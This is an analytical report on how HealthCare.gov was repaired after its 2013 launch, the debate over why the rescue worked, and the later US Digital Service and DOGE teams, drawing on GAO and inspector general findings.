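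CMS had also put off the FFM's financial management module to concentrate on the launch, so staff handled tax credit payments to insurers manually. The inspector general's auditors found that under this process CMS could not confirm that payments were correct for each enrollee, or that it paid only for people who had paid their own share of the premium. Coverage began only after an enrollee paid the first premium, so an insurer could have received money for someone it did not insure. CMS moved most insurers to an automated calculation in January 2016, 27 months after the launch, and still had other parts of the payment system to finish.

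An applicant would not have noticed either problem while using the site. The problems also could not show up in response time or error rate, the measures that had guided the repair since October.

### From CGI Federal to Accenture

CMS began considering a replacement for CGI Federal around the time it made QSSI the systems integrator. It chose Accenture, a consulting and technology company that had worked on several state marketplaces and had built the Internal Revenue Service's connection to the Hub. To save time, CMS skipped an open competition and used a letter contract, which lets a company start work before the two sides have settled the full terms. CGI Federal's officials told the inspector general that they learned of the decision from The Washington Post, a few days before Accenture's people arrived.

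The handover had three phases:

1. In January and February 2014, CGI Federal stayed in charge while Accenture's staff shadowed and supported it.
2. In March, Accenture took the lead and CGI Federal supported it.
3. From April, after enrollment had closed, Accenture did the work and consulted CGI Federal's experts when it needed them.

Brooks had warned that a new team in effect starts a project over. CMS reduced that risk by paying for an overlap of about three months, in which Accenture could learn the system from the people who had built it. The overlap created another risk, because the lead contractor changed just before the final deadline. Managers at both companies said the transition went smoothly, but it was not quick. Accenture was still correcting old coding problems after April, and GAO notes that Accenture's contract consisted almost entirely of new development and major fixes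 to existing software.

### The cost to the staff

Most of the outside engineers could go home after a few weeks or months, but the CMS staff had been working long hours on the marketplace since 2011 and had to prepare for another enrollment period. During the repairs, some staff and contractors had slept in nearby hotels and worked 24-hour shifts. In 2014, both groups told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they were struggling to maintain their focus and energy. Some key people left CMS or moved to other programs because of the strain, and others said they might do so once the marketplace was better established.

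CMS's total staff also fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2014, largely because of a hiring freeze and normal departures, so HealthCare.gov doesn't account for all the losses. Each departure added to the work of those who stayed and took away knowledge and working relationships. A replacement needs the same ramp-up time as the added staff in Brooks's law, and the colleague best able to help may have left.

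Other CMS programs lent people to the marketplace. One senior official thought this had only a modest effect on those programs because the agency was so large. Leaders encouraged employees to take leave and tried to set more realistic deadlines, but the inspector general doubted that staff fatigue would ease soon, given the work planned through 2016.

### Marketplace Lite and the replacement systems

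A small group called Marketplace Lite, or MPL, did much of the work on the replacement systems that CMS had ordered in late 2013. *The Secret Startup that Saved the Worst Website in America* (The Atlantic, 2015) credits the team with fixing small faults in the live site and building a new application during its 16 months, in a passage quoted by the blog pbokelly (2015). According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, the members were designers and developers, mostly younger than the tech surge engineers, and they stayed after others had left.

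The new application, App 2.0, was a short form for people in simple situations. In a privacy assessment, HHS compared it to the 1040-EZ tax form. Paul Smith, who was still advising the government, said he expected a high percentage of applicants to qualify for it (Adams, 2014, *Simpler Enrollment Application Planned for Fall Health Law Sign-Up*). CMS first offered it in September 2014 to people signing up outside the yearly enrollment period, usually after an event such as marriage or the loss of other insurance. This gave the developers real users two months before the yearly rush, the kind of small start Mike Abbott had wanted in 2013.

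The new login, the Scalable Login System (SLS), served only HealthCare.gov, unlike EIDM. The figures below come from The Atlantic, except for the uptime of SLS, which comes from *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* by the US Digital Service, a White House technology office founded after the rescue.

| Measure | Old system | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete the application | 20 minutes | 9 minutes |
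| Pages in the application | 76 | At most 16 |
| Share of users who completed it | 55% | 85% |
| Time for a login request | 2 to 10 seconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Login uptime | 91% | 99.99% |
| Cost to build the login | $250 million | $4 million |
| Cost to maintain the login | $70 million | $1 million |

The login was down for about two hours a day at 91 percent uptime, and for about four minutes a month at 99.99 percent. A shorter application also has fewer pages on which something can go wrong. If each page failed at the December 2013 error rate of 0.75 percent, an applicant would have a 56 percent chance of getting through 76 pages without an error, and an 89 percent chance of getting through 16. These figures are close to the completion rates of 55 and 85 percent, though the match is partly luck, because people also abandon forms for reasons unrelated to errors.

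If App 2.0 took only the simpler cases, the comparison overstates its benefit, because those applicants would have been more likely to finish any form. The inspector general writes that CMS used App 2.0 for all new customers in the second enrollment period, which does not quite match the descriptions by Smith and HHS. Under either account, some of the improvement probably came from differences in who used the form.

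The Atlantic's ratio of more than 60 to 1 in login costs overstates the saving on HealthCare.gov, because EIDM's budget paid for a system that also handled Medicare and other programs. The saving was still substantial by the government's account. According to 18F (2015), another federal technology office, Eric Maland of the US Digital Service explained in a 2015 talk how his team of eight developers had helped save tens of millions of dollars a year.

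Some officials found it hard to work in small steps. Yu, a member of the MPL team, told The Atlantic that officials who wanted to try agile development had drawn up a three-month plan with five sprints already scheduled. When Yu asked what would happen if the team learned something in the third week that required changing the rest of the plan, they said the plan could not change.

### The cuts of April 2014

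On 1 April 2014, the day after enrollment closed, CMS began planning for the next period, which would open on 15 November. Managers from the technical, policy and communications offices and the Administrator's office met for three days of what CMS called "ruthless prioritization". They listed the functions they wanted, and technical and business staff estimated the people, time and money each would need. The group then cut about half the list.

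CMS made some painful cuts. It postponed the automated payment system again, along with tools to help people choose a plan. It also dropped the part of automatic renewal that would have checked whether existing customers who did not choose a plan by 15 December still qualified for financial help. Renewal was new that year because nobody had a policy to renew in 2013, and some staff thought it made the second year harder than the first.

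These cuts left developers more than seven months to work on the shorter list, unlike those of August 2013. CMS also postponed unready work sooner. It had put off the anonymous shopper tool 11 days before the first enrollment period, but it deferred part of the new plan comparison tool about five months before the second and moved the effort to App 2.0. When SLS was not ready in late summer, CMS and its contractors turned part of EIDM into a separate login for HealthCare.gov, the Insurance Marketplace Authentication System (IMAS), and finished it by October.

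CMS set 7 October as the "pens down" date, 39 days before enrollment opened. After that, programmers could change the code only to fix problems found in testing. The Change Control Board, which had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, had begun meeting daily in early 2014. QSSI scheduled the use of the test computers, and CMS bought more of them. But testing of the function that told insurers whether a customer had renewed or switched slipped from August to October.

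In the last weeks CMS again moved technical staff over from other divisions, as it had in August 2013. The inspector general reports no trouble from this, despite Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers joined a system that already worked, with settled requirements and people whose job was to coordinate them, and CMS had reduced the amount of work months earlier.

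### Permanent jobs in place of heroics

"We tried to step away from heroics," a CMS official at the XOC told the inspector general. The ad hoc team had depended on a few exceptional people working exceptional hours, which CMS could not expect of its staff every autumn. It therefore turned the work that Dickerson and his colleagues had done into regular posts:

- A Pit Boss, employed by a contractor, managed incidents and made sure that teams coordinated their changes to the system.
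- A Floor General, employed by CMS, organized the work at the XOC and reported problems to the Executive On Call, a senior CMS leader on a 24-hour shift who could make decisions at any time.
- A permanent team of site reliability engineers advised on keeping the service running.

Staff also practiced with simulated failures. In September 2014 CMS opened a second center, in its policy office, to track problems that insurers and customers reported, so that the XOC could concentrate on the technology. An open telephone line connected the two centers.

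CMS also changed its leadership. In June 2014 a manager who had worked for a contractor during the repair joined CMS as Principal Deputy Administrator, and in August CMS appointed a chief executive for the marketplace. Senior leaders now attended meetings so regularly that a problem with a single health plan in one state reached the Administrator and was resolved within hours. Most staff welcomed the faster decisions, but some officials thought the leaders had overcorrected and were "managing to a punch list" at the expense of longer-term planning. CMS expected senior leaders to become less involved as the program matured.

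### The second enrollment period

On 15 November 2014 HealthCare.gov had more than 650,000 visitors, who submitted about 60,000 applications. CMS recorded no system outages during the enrollment period, although 1.86 million people used the site on the busiest day. The site could support 250,000 people at once, five times the capacity CMS had claimed in December 2013. The median login took 3.21 seconds, compared with 18.46 seconds in the first enrollment period. According to the U.S. Digital Service, enrollments through the site rose from 5.3 million to 8.8 million.

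The login figures reflect more than the MPL team's work. SLS went live only in February 2015, and CMS finished moving users to it in March, so most people in the second period logged in through IMAS, the reworked part of EIDM. The median for the first period also includes the worst weeks of October 2013, and the ad hoc team had already made the site much faster by December. Existing customers could also renew automatically without visiting the site, which reduced the load.

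According to GAO, even with "no outages," some people had technical problems or long waits at the call center and could not finish by the 15 February deadline, so CMS extended it to 22 February.

### The faults GAO still found

GAO's March 2015 report credited CMS with adding capacity and improving its software reviews, but still found serious weaknesses. In July 2014, independent assessors hired by CMS had identified over 11,000 critical code violations in the eligibility and enrollment module alone. Critical violations were coding practices that could cause major failures or make the software hard to maintain. A September 2013 assessment had counted 45 critical errors across three modules. The two assessments probably counted different things, since the code is unlikely to have become hundreds of times worse in ten months.

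The paperwork was also weak. Nextgov's *GAO* (2015) reported that 84 percent of one set of requirements for the eligibility and enrollment modules lacked adequate documentation of the business process they were meant to serve. None of the 11 test plans written after the first launch explained how CMS would check the quality of the testing, and nine did not define what counted as passing. CMS introduced a new approval process for requirements in June 2014, but Nextgov's *HHS CIO to get more control over HealthCare.gov* (2015) reported that GAO found CMS did not follow it consistently.

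Much of GAO's evidence dates from before the second enrollment period, so CMS may have fixed some of these problems by then. The site's steady performance that winter shows that a well-run operations center can keep a service running despite poor code. But poor code and missing test criteria make every later change slower and riskier, and CMS still had to build the payment system.

In September 2014 GAO made 28 security recommendations after finding, among other things, that CMS did not always require strong passwords or install software updates. A hacker had broken into a HealthCare.gov test server that summer, though CMS knew of no stolen personal information. In early 2015 the FFM sent incorrect tax forms to thousands of people who had received the tax credit, and the Internal Revenue Service had to give them more time to file.

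## The dispute over why the rescue worked

People who worked on the repair of HealthCare.gov or studied it later have given at least five explanations for its success. Anyone who hopes to repeat the rescue has to choose among them. If a few exceptional engineers saved the site, an agency in trouble should find such people. If the existing staff did most of the work once somebody organized them, the agency might manage without outsiders. If the faults were easy to fix, the method may not work on a harder system.

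### A few exceptional engineers

In the popular story, as the Benton Institute summarizes it, Silicon Valley developers rescued the site from disorganized contractors and bureaucratic mismanagement. Brill, who tells it in the most detail, writes that Washington contractors spent over $300 million on a site that failed, and that the ad hoc team did its work in about a tenth of the time they had taken. He blames the failure on hiring companies whose main skill is winning contracts. The U.S. Digital Service credits the turnaround to "small teams of America's brightest digital talent."

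The first week supports this view. CMS and its contractors had worked on the live site for more than two weeks and could not show which component was failing. Within five days of their first visit, the newcomers had installed monitoring and made pages load much faster. Ad Hoc, a company two of them founded, stresses that they all had experience with high-traffic websites. Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of the government technology nonprofit Code for America, was in Washington when the site failed. In Stanford eCorner's *Big Opportunities Draw Big Talent* (2015), she concluded that meaningful problems attract talented people and that government needs technologists to carry out its policies.

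But Brill's comparison of times is unfair to the contractors. They had to build the site, while the ad hoc team started with an existing one and had the contractors' engineers to help repair it. Brill also writes that Dickerson's stand-ups, a way of organizing people, saved the site.

If the site had depended on a few individuals, it should have performed worse after they left. Burt went home on 6 December and Dickerson returned to Google on 5 January, yet the error rate was still dropping at the end of January. When Brill visited the operations center early in 2014, the average response time was 0.343 seconds. This is a weak test because some of Dickerson's recruits stayed until March, but the site evidently no longer needed the first arrivals. The U.S. Digital Service and Ad Hoc also grew out of the rescue, so they have a reason to prefer the explanation that credits a few individuals.

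### Leadership and organization

A CMS official told the HHS Office of Inspector General, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." The inspector general's case study supports that view. Before the launch, no leader or team at CMS could assess the whole project and then either change its course or go directly to someone who could. In October, Park's group assessed the project and Zients had the authority to act.

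Park's part in the project is good evidence for this explanation. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the US chief technology officer, Park's post at the time, among the officials who asked for more detailed progress reports in September 2013 and offered to help. Park was as capable then as he was in October, but the offer changed little. By 17 October the president wanted to know whether anyone could save the site, and Park was working on it full time.

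GovCIO Media's *Lessons Learned Over a Decade with Health Care Marketplace*, a later retelling, also treats the organizational surge as more important than the technical one. Harvard Business Publishing's teaching case *HealthCare.gov: The Crash and the Fix (B)* (2015) covers the strategy and processes that CMS used after the failed launch.

When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked CMS staff and contractors why the work had gone so well, they gave three main reasons. CMS and CGI Federal staff had opened up their work to the newcomers, the new leaders and engineers had brought structure and discipline, and everyone felt the urgency of making the site work. Only the second reason is about leadership, and it groups the new managers with the new engineers, so the interviews can't show whether the managers would have succeeded without the engineers. The inspector general had also set out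 to study management, and so was more likely to find management causes than technical ones.

Better leadership would not by itself have uncovered the excessive database queries. A new chief relying on the reports CMS's leaders received in September would probably have been as wrong as they were.

### The engineers who were already there

On 20 October 2013, two days after the ad hoc team's first visit, The New York Times reported that contractors had already identified most of the main problems but the administration was slow to order the repairs. KFF Health News' *‘Tech Surge’ Mounted To Fix Healthcare.gov* quotes the story. If the contractors were right, they mainly needed permission to make the repairs.

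Much of what happened next fits this explanation. Brill describes dozens of contractors' engineers working through the list of faults, and they must have made most of the more than 400 fixes completed by 1 December, since the ad hoc team was far too small to have done so. Ruth Ann Dorrill, who co-wrote the inspector general's case study, said in an HHS podcast that "a few" technological experts had joined additional staff from CMS and the contractors. Dickerson told Brill that engineers will want to solve things if someone can get the managers out of the way. Smith writes that the visitors needed CGI Federal's team to succeed, and that its members would not have worked with people who had come to cast blame.

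Pahlka's later remarks are closer to this view than her 2015 remarks were. When she published her book *Recoding America*, she told City Journal that failures such as HealthCare.gov involve hardworking civil servants in a system "collapsing under its own weight."

In Patrick McKenzie's interview *Fixing government technology, with Mikey Dickerson*, about 12 years after the rescue, Dickerson explained why capable staff might hold back. He said civil servants get almost no reward for exceptional work and almost no punishment for ordinary delay, but trying something unusual that goes wrong can end a career. In such a workplace, even a sensible exception to the rules needs a senior person to take the risk, as a CMS leader did on the night of 18 October by letting the visitors install monitoring outside the release process.

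The contractors claimed to have known the main problems, while in Smith's account neither they nor CMS could identify the failing component. Both accounts may be accurate despite the apparent conflict. An engineer can have a long list of real faults without knowing which of them stops the most applicants, and the teams had no measurements that would have shown this.

CMS had also been much less open to outsiders before the launch. The House Oversight Committee's *Behind the Curtain of the HealthCare.gov Rollout* (2014) quotes an HHS official who complained about Henry Chao, the CMS deputy chief information officer who ran the technical build, and suggested a "covert ops mission" to replace the part of CMS's software that applied the marketplace's rules. An HHS employee who had moved to CMS was quietly passing information about security tests back to HHS. The committee had a Republican majority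 and chose quotations that embarrassed the administration, but the emails show serious distrust between two groups of technologists in the same department.

Public failure seems to have changed this. Rohan Bhobe, a member of the tech surge who later ran the software company Nava, told GovCIO Media that such a failure "makes the soil more fertile" for change. The engineers may have been able and willing all along, but their agency accepted help only after the site had failed publicly.

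### Hardware, money and time

Developers and testers said in September 2013 that they were months behind. By 1 December they had received two more months, the president's attention, much more computing power, and as much money and staff as Zients wanted to add. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that progress accelerated in mid-November, once Terremark had added capacity. On this view, CMS simply opened the site two months too early and then finished it.

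Chao's book, *Success or Failure?*, gives a broadly similar account. The publisher's description emphasizes nontechnical causes, such as late policy decisions and new security and privacy rules that involved several agencies. It also presents 1 October as "the starting line". If that is right, part of what the public saw as a rescue was the remaining work on an unfinished project.

But extra time did little in the first two and a half weeks of October, when most people still could not get onto the site. Terremark had more than doubled the site's capacity just before the launch, and that had not been enough either. The first big gain in speed came from caching on 22 October, weeks before the hardware upgrades of late November.

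The site's capacity also seems to have grown more than hardware alone can explain. If the site could hold 5,000 people at once in October (a generous reading of "a few thousand") and 50,000 on 1 December, its capacity grew tenfold. The largest gain CMS reported from any single upgrade was fivefold, and the servers that ran the application only doubled in capacity. CMS's list may leave out equipment that Terremark added earlier, but more efficient software probably accounted for a good part of the difference.

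### An easy problem

Dickerson has played down the technical difficulty. "The solution to the lack of monitoring was to install monitoring," he told a conference audience in 2015, according to Nextgov. Because nobody was in charge, he had everyone come to the same room. He told McKenzie that technologists in government do more good by fixing flat tires than by fitting jet engines.

The repairs support his view. Caching and the enrollment-ID patch dealt with the kinds of faults that thousands of engineers at large internet companies had seen before, so the White House could find suitable people by phone within a few days.

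Two weeks after the launch, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Software is Hard* (2013) that failures and delays are almost the norm in large software projects and that nobody should have been surprised. His view is compatible with Dickerson's, though it seems opposed, because Bellovin was writing about building large systems and Dickerson about keeping a website running. CMS's later record supports both. The repair team made the public pages usable in about six weeks, but the automated payment system for insurers, which the team did not try to finish, reached most insurers only in January 2016.

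The easy-problem explanation also clarifies how the outsiders contributed. It helped a great deal that they had seen the same faults before, though they did not need to be brilliant. A capable programmer who has never worked on a busy website can fail to solve a problem that is easy for someone with ten years of experience on such sites.

### August and October compared

CMS tried to save the project by adding people both before and after the launch. Comparing these attempts is the closest thing to an experiment in this case.

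| | August 2013 | From 18 October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| People added | 60 CMS staff | About half a dozen outsiders at first, alongside CMS and contractor staff added since the launch |
| Leadership | A chief operating officer with an unannounced second job | Zients, with QSSI as systems integrator and Dickerson running the daily work |
| Information | Status reports and demonstrations | Live measurements on a shared screen |
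| State of the site | Unfinished, with no users | Open to the public and failing |
| Deadline | 1 October, already fixed | 30 November, proposed by the engineers |
| Result | Failed launch | Usable site by 1 December |

The number of people clearly did not decide the outcome. The August group was about ten times the size of the first outside team and achieved far less. CMS also had not called in its own best-placed technologists. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the agency's chief technology officer, chief information officer and most of its technical office had no part in developing the site, and CMS could have asked similar officials at HHS.

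During the August effort, the chief operating officer told a meeting that the project was "a blame-free zone" and that everyone had to be open and honest, which is close to the first rule that Dickerson posted two months later. But about a month before the launch, when CMS's leaders asked CGI Federal for a live demonstration of the application, the company showed them still images. The HHS Office of Inspector General quotes a CMS technical official who compared this to test-driving a Ferrari by looking at photographs of one. Two live demonstrations followed and went well, but CMS's leaders still did not understand how much trouble the project was in. In late October, anyone in the operations center could see from the screens whether the site was working, so people had less to gain from hiding a problem.

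August is an imperfect comparison because the site had no users, so nobody could have watched real traffic or repaired faults that only heavy use would reveal. The first half of October is a better one because the site was live. CMS and its contractors were adding staff then, but they had no shared monitoring and nobody to coordinate them, and progress was slow. A live site and more staff were therefore probably not enough to produce the recovery.

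The comparison cannot separate the other causes, because they arrived almost together. The government shutdown ended on 17 October, so offices that had been working with about a third of their staff were full again the day before the outsiders came. Monitoring began on the night of the 18th, HHS announced Zients's role on the 22nd, and QSSI became the integrator on the 24th. The order of events helps a little, because caching cut the load time two days before the first stand-up, so the first measurable gain did not depend on the new way of working. Most of the fixes came after that stand-up. This suggests that people found the worst faults through measurement and experience, and that organization let them fix hundreds of smaller ones.

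Measuring the outsiders' contribution would require a similar failure that an agency repaired with the same leadership and monitoring but no outsiders. The second enrollment period is only a rough substitute. CMS ran the site that winter without a system outage, with permanent staff in the jobs that Dickerson's team had created. But by then CMS had a new main contractor, a simpler application and engineers from the U.S. Digital Service, and the site already worked.

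Asking the participants won't settle the dispute either. Dickerson told McKenzie that nobody on the project could see "the whole elephant", and that he usually finds the lessons people who worked on it took away "wildly unpredictable". McKenzie had met government employees who concluded that a large software project was a political risk to avoid.

### The states that gave up their sites

Several states' own marketplaces failed as badly as the federal one. Oregon and Nevada gave up on their systems and used HealthCare.gov in the second enrollment period, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Maryland and Massachusetts are closer comparisons, because both brought in Optum, the UnitedHealth company that owned QSSI, during the first enrollment period. Both still replaced their software, Maryland with the system Connecticut had built and Massachusetts with a commercial product.

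The company that had coordinated the federal repair did not save the original software in either state. That counts against the idea that a competent integrator is enough to rescue a failing site, but the states also had choices that the White House lacked. In October 2013, replacing HealthCare.gov would have meant losing most of the first year's enrollment. The states decided in the spring of 2014, when the first enrollment period was over or nearly over and the next was more than six months away. By then they could also copy a working marketplace or join the federal one.

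Replacing the software was therefore a reasonable decision for a state even if a team could have repaired it, so the states' decisions do not prove that their code was worse than CGI Federal's or that their rescuers were less able. They do show that the case for repairing HealthCare.gov depended partly on timing.

### Why Brooks's law did not stop the rescue

Many commentators expected the tech surge to make things worse, as Brooks's law predicts. The Dish (2013), a political blog, quoted the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thought the existing programmers would lose time training and coordinating the new ones. Business Insider's *Here's The Famous Management Book* warned that the surge "could be disastrous." In InformIT's *Lessons in Software Project Management from Healthcare.gov*, two people who had written a book on managing programmers argued that the law applied to "experts" too, and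 doubted the promise to fix the site by the end of November. The investor Brad Feld (2013) recommended instead taking people off the project, reducing its scope and releasing it sooner.

Brooks was skeptical too. He told Rose Hoban of North Carolina Health News that "many hands make more work" because the team has to divide the job into more parts and define how they fit together. But he also worried that the project had many contractors and nobody in charge, and that CMS had kept integration, the hardest part, for itself without having the necessary experience. The White House and CMS dealt with both problems in the same week the outsiders arrived.

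The most specific warning came from Mark Douglas, a retired Air Force colonel who had seen a $5 billion military software project collapse. In InformationWeek's *Lessons For HealthCare.gov*, he said that bringing new people into custom code is extremely difficult, expensive and slow, and advised organizations not to spend the money unless their own team was "literally incapable of fixing the problems." He cited reports that HealthCare.gov had more than 500 million lines of code. That figure is hard to believe, but even at a hundredth of it, someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would have needed about 174 days to read all the code.

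The outsiders measured the running site, found where it was slow, and asked the people who had written that part, rather than trying to read all the code. A performance monitor works in much the same way on any large website, so engineers who knew the tool could use it on their first night. They needed days to get up to speed on diagnosis, but would have needed months to learn the code itself. This approach also fits Douglas's other advice, to keep the good people already on the project and to establish the real causes of the failure before choosing a solution.

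The small size of the team mattered as well. Let *V* be the number of people who already know a system and *k* the number of newcomers. Suppose, as in Brooks's example, that one veteran spends a month training two newcomers, who produce nothing themselves in that time. The number of veterans still working is then *V* − *k*/2. If the newcomers' advice makes each of those veterans *r* times as productive, the project gains during the month only if

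*r* > *V*/(*V* − *k*/2).

In August, with 51 veterans and 60 newcomers, *r* would have had to exceed 51/21, or about 2.4, for the newcomers to be worth their training time. For six outsiders among the 100 or so people at Dickerson's stand-ups, it had to exceed only 100/97, or about 1.03, so improving everyone else's work by 4 percent would have been enough. The actual improvement was probably much larger, because the team made several times as many releases in November as in October, even if returning staff and new hardware account for some of that increase.

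The White House and CMS also did what Brooks himself recommended for a late project. They set a new date, two months after the original, and kept cutting the work. On 27 November CMS put off the small-business site for another year. Feld's advice to reduce the scope was sound in that respect, but the timing of the cuts matters. Dorrill said the cuts just before the launch caused more problems, because it is hard to remove one piece of a system without affecting the others.

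Some software engineers doubt the law in general. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* quotes Steve McConnell, who wrote in 1999 that he had often repeated it but no longer thought it true. HealthCare.gov is a poor counterexample, though, because the law describes what happened there in August and early October quite well. It also describes part of the rescue itself. Smith helped write the first patch for the ID generator while the system was still new to him, which is the kind of work Brooks had in mind, and the team had to remove the patch.

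## Attempts to repeat the method in the US government, 2014 to 2026

In August 2014 Obama founded the US Digital Service and put Mikey Dickerson in charge. The aim was to see whether the strategy that had rescued HealthCare.gov would work on other government problems, according to a biography of Dickerson published around 2016 by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. The rescue had benefited from a public failure, a fixed deadline and a president who asked about progress almost daily. Most of the Digital Service's projects had none of these.

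### How the Digital Service entered an agency

The service was part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management. It began under the government's chief information officer. By December 2016 OMB had decided that the service's head should report to a more senior official, the deputy director for management. The U.S. Digital Service's *Report to Congress* (2016) gives the service's budget for that fiscal year as $14 million and reports that the service had placed over 200 technologists in government on limited-term tours.

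The service ranked possible projects first by how many people they would help and how great the need was, then by cost-effectiveness, and then by whether other agencies could reuse the result. Some engagements were two-week "sprints" to diagnose a problem. In others, a few engineers, designers and product managers joined the agency's program for months and worked beside its staff and contractors.

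The teams had less power than the ad hoc team had in practice in 2013, when Zients backed it. They couldn't order contractors to do anything, so they relied on agency leaders to act on their advice. The team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) met regularly with the secretary and deputy secretary. At the State Department, the service described itself as a technical consultant that also helped divisions talk to each other. It found that the agency often already had the expertise and the best solution.

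The US Digital Service's work at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a good example of the method. In May 2015 the IRS took down an online tool that gave taxpayers their records, because criminals were using stolen personal data to get past its identity check. Three people from the Digital Service began working with the agency that October. They tested designs on users every week and helped the IRS record errors in enough detail to rank them. The IRS opened the new login to its own employees in March 2016, to a small share of the public in May and to everyone in June. By then the error rate had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

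Mike Abbott thought CMS should have opened HealthCare.gov gradually like this. But the IRS tool was offline for about 13 months, while the 2013 team made HealthCare.gov usable in under two months. The IRS could wait because it could still mail people their records.

### What the service achieved, by its own account

| Project | Earlier situation | Reported result by late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic immigration system | New software every quarter | New software every week; 25% of applications processed electronically |
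| VA health care application | 62 online applications a day | More than 500 a day |
| VA disability appeals | Files often reached the appeals board with errors or missing documents | A new tool checked 87% of paperless appeals |
| IRS tax records | Online tool closed | 2.7 million records retrieved by 22 August |
| Refugee admissions | Officers approved forms with an ink stamp, where the file was | A digital stamp saved two to eight weeks in thousands of cases |
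| Defense Department websites | An outside audit would have cost an estimated $1 million | Invited hackers found 138 vulnerabilities for $150,000 |

These figures come from a report that Dickerson signed and sent to the Congress that funded his office, and some look inflated. The report credits the small 2013 team with helping eight million people sign up for insurance, but its own timeline shows that only 5.3 million of them used HealthCare.gov. The VA comparison is also doubtful. The report puts online applications in 2015 at 10 percent of 582,000, or about 160 a day. From that baseline, the new form roughly tripled online applications rather than multiplying them by eight, which is still a large improvement for a small team.

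The report covers only the projects the service considered its most effective, so it doesn't show how many others stalled. It omits the Social Security Administration's system for processing disability cases, which Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) names among the projects on which the service had advised. The omission doesn't prove that the project failed. Other work was unfinished. The VA was still moving material from 514 public websites to a single new one, and three quarters of immigration applications were not yet electronic two years after the service began helping.

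The closest parallel to HealthCare.gov was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which many visa applications depend on. Nextgov reports that the Digital Service helped stabilize the database during an outage of several weeks in 2015. The service's account of its work at State begins that December and does not describe the outage, so it is hard to judge how much the service contributed to the recovery.

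### GAO's review and the chief information officers

GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) examined 13 of the service's projects at 11 agencies and surveyed the managers responsible. Six were very satisfied, three were moderately satisfied, and four did not reply. Managers could be satisfied with the extra engineers without knowing how their projects would have gone without them. GAO also found that the service had measured progress on only one of its goals.

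GAO asked OMB to set measurable outcomes for the Digital Service as a whole and then assess the results. OMB generally agreed, but told GAO in December 2022 and again in May 2024 that it planned no further action. The Digital Service preferred to report on each project separately. Separate reports are reasonable for such varied work, but they left the government without an overall test of the method ten years after adopting it.

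GAO also looked at how the teams dealt with agencies' chief information officers (CIOs), who are legally responsible for managing their agencies' technology. Only one of the four agencies it studied closely had defined the relationship between its digital team and its CIO. A team could therefore change a system that the CIO would have to answer for. The finding makes conflict likely but does not document any, so Nextgov's headline about "sidestepping" slightly overstates the evidence. According to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama’s Tech Teams* (2016), lawmakers at a House hearing in June 2016 raised other doubts, including whether a model built on short rotations from industry could last.

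The agencies later settled the question in different ways. A 2017 charter at HHS gave the head of the department's digital team unrestricted access to the CIO and a say in technology budgets. In 2020, the VA moved its digital team into an office under the CIO. Such arrangements reduce the risk of disputes over authority, but a team that reports to the CIO may find it harder to say that the CIO's own project is failing.

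### The DOGE teams

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order renaming the service the US DOGE Service, after his "Department of Government Efficiency", and moving it from OMB to a separate unit of the Executive Office of the President. The order also created a temporary organization inside the service, due to end on 4 July 2026. Agency heads had to set up DOGE teams and give the service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). Later orders told agencies to prepare large staff cuts and to review contracts, grants and leases in consultation with the teams.

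Unlike the engineers of 2013, the DOGE teams had a written presidential order behind them. Agency heads still formally made the decisions, so the teams did not have complete direct authority, but they came closer to it than any other team that grew out of the HealthCare.gov rescue had.

The teams also had a different purpose. They were supposed to modernize software, but in the first months they focused on cutting staff and spending. Their record is therefore better evidence of what authority can do inside an agency than of whether it can repair a broken system.

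The Treasury's payment systems, which handle most federal payments, show how quickly the teams gained access. The Treasury appointed one DOGE team employee on 21 January. By 31 January this person could view, copy and print data in two payment systems, and a third followed on 3 February. The employee resigned three days later. GAO found that:

- The employee had not signed the security rules. Officials assumed that anyone with an agency laptop must already have done so.
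- The employee had not completed the required security training.
- For about a day the employee could also change data in one system, because an administrator misread a request that had gone through several versions. GAO found no evidence of any changes.
- The employee sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval.

The Treasury bureau that runs the systems had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. The bureau was as responsible for these faults as the new employee was, and a slower process might have caught them. CMS's exception for outsiders in October 2013 covered only a monitoring tool, whereas the Treasury employee had access to personal data on people the government pays.

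Other audits found less cause for concern. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) reports weaknesses despite the favorable conclusion in its title. At the National Labor Relations Board, DOGE staff did not access computer systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025, according to GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026).

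The courts disagreed about how far the president's order could reach. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* describes a case that unions and retirees brought over DOGE's access to Social Security records. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily barred DOGE from the records, finding that the government had not explained why a handful of staff needed nearly all of them. She later ordered the staff to delete what they had taken. On 6 June the Supreme Court voted six to three to let access resume while the case continued. Because this was an emergency order, it did not settle whether the access was lawful.

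### What authority could not supply

DOGE published its results on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which by July 2026 claimed $215 billion in total savings, including $110 billion from canceled contracts, grants and leases. GAO could not verify the method behind 96 percent of the grant savings (*DOGE Wall of Receipts*, 2026). Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. ABC News' *DOGE's claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) reports, based on GAO's findings, that $27.4 billion of the claimed savings, about a quarter of the $110 billion, never happened.

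The largest example in GAO's summary is a contract for computer services at more than 700 military treatment facilities, which DOGE marked for termination and counted as $1.7 billion saved. Defense Health Agency officials persuaded DOGE not to cancel the contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026), but the claimed savings stayed on the page. The lease terminations had the same problem on a larger scale. At the end of March 2025, DOGE listed 679 leases for termination. By January 2026 it had removed 415 of them, or 61 percent, because the government no longer planned to end them.

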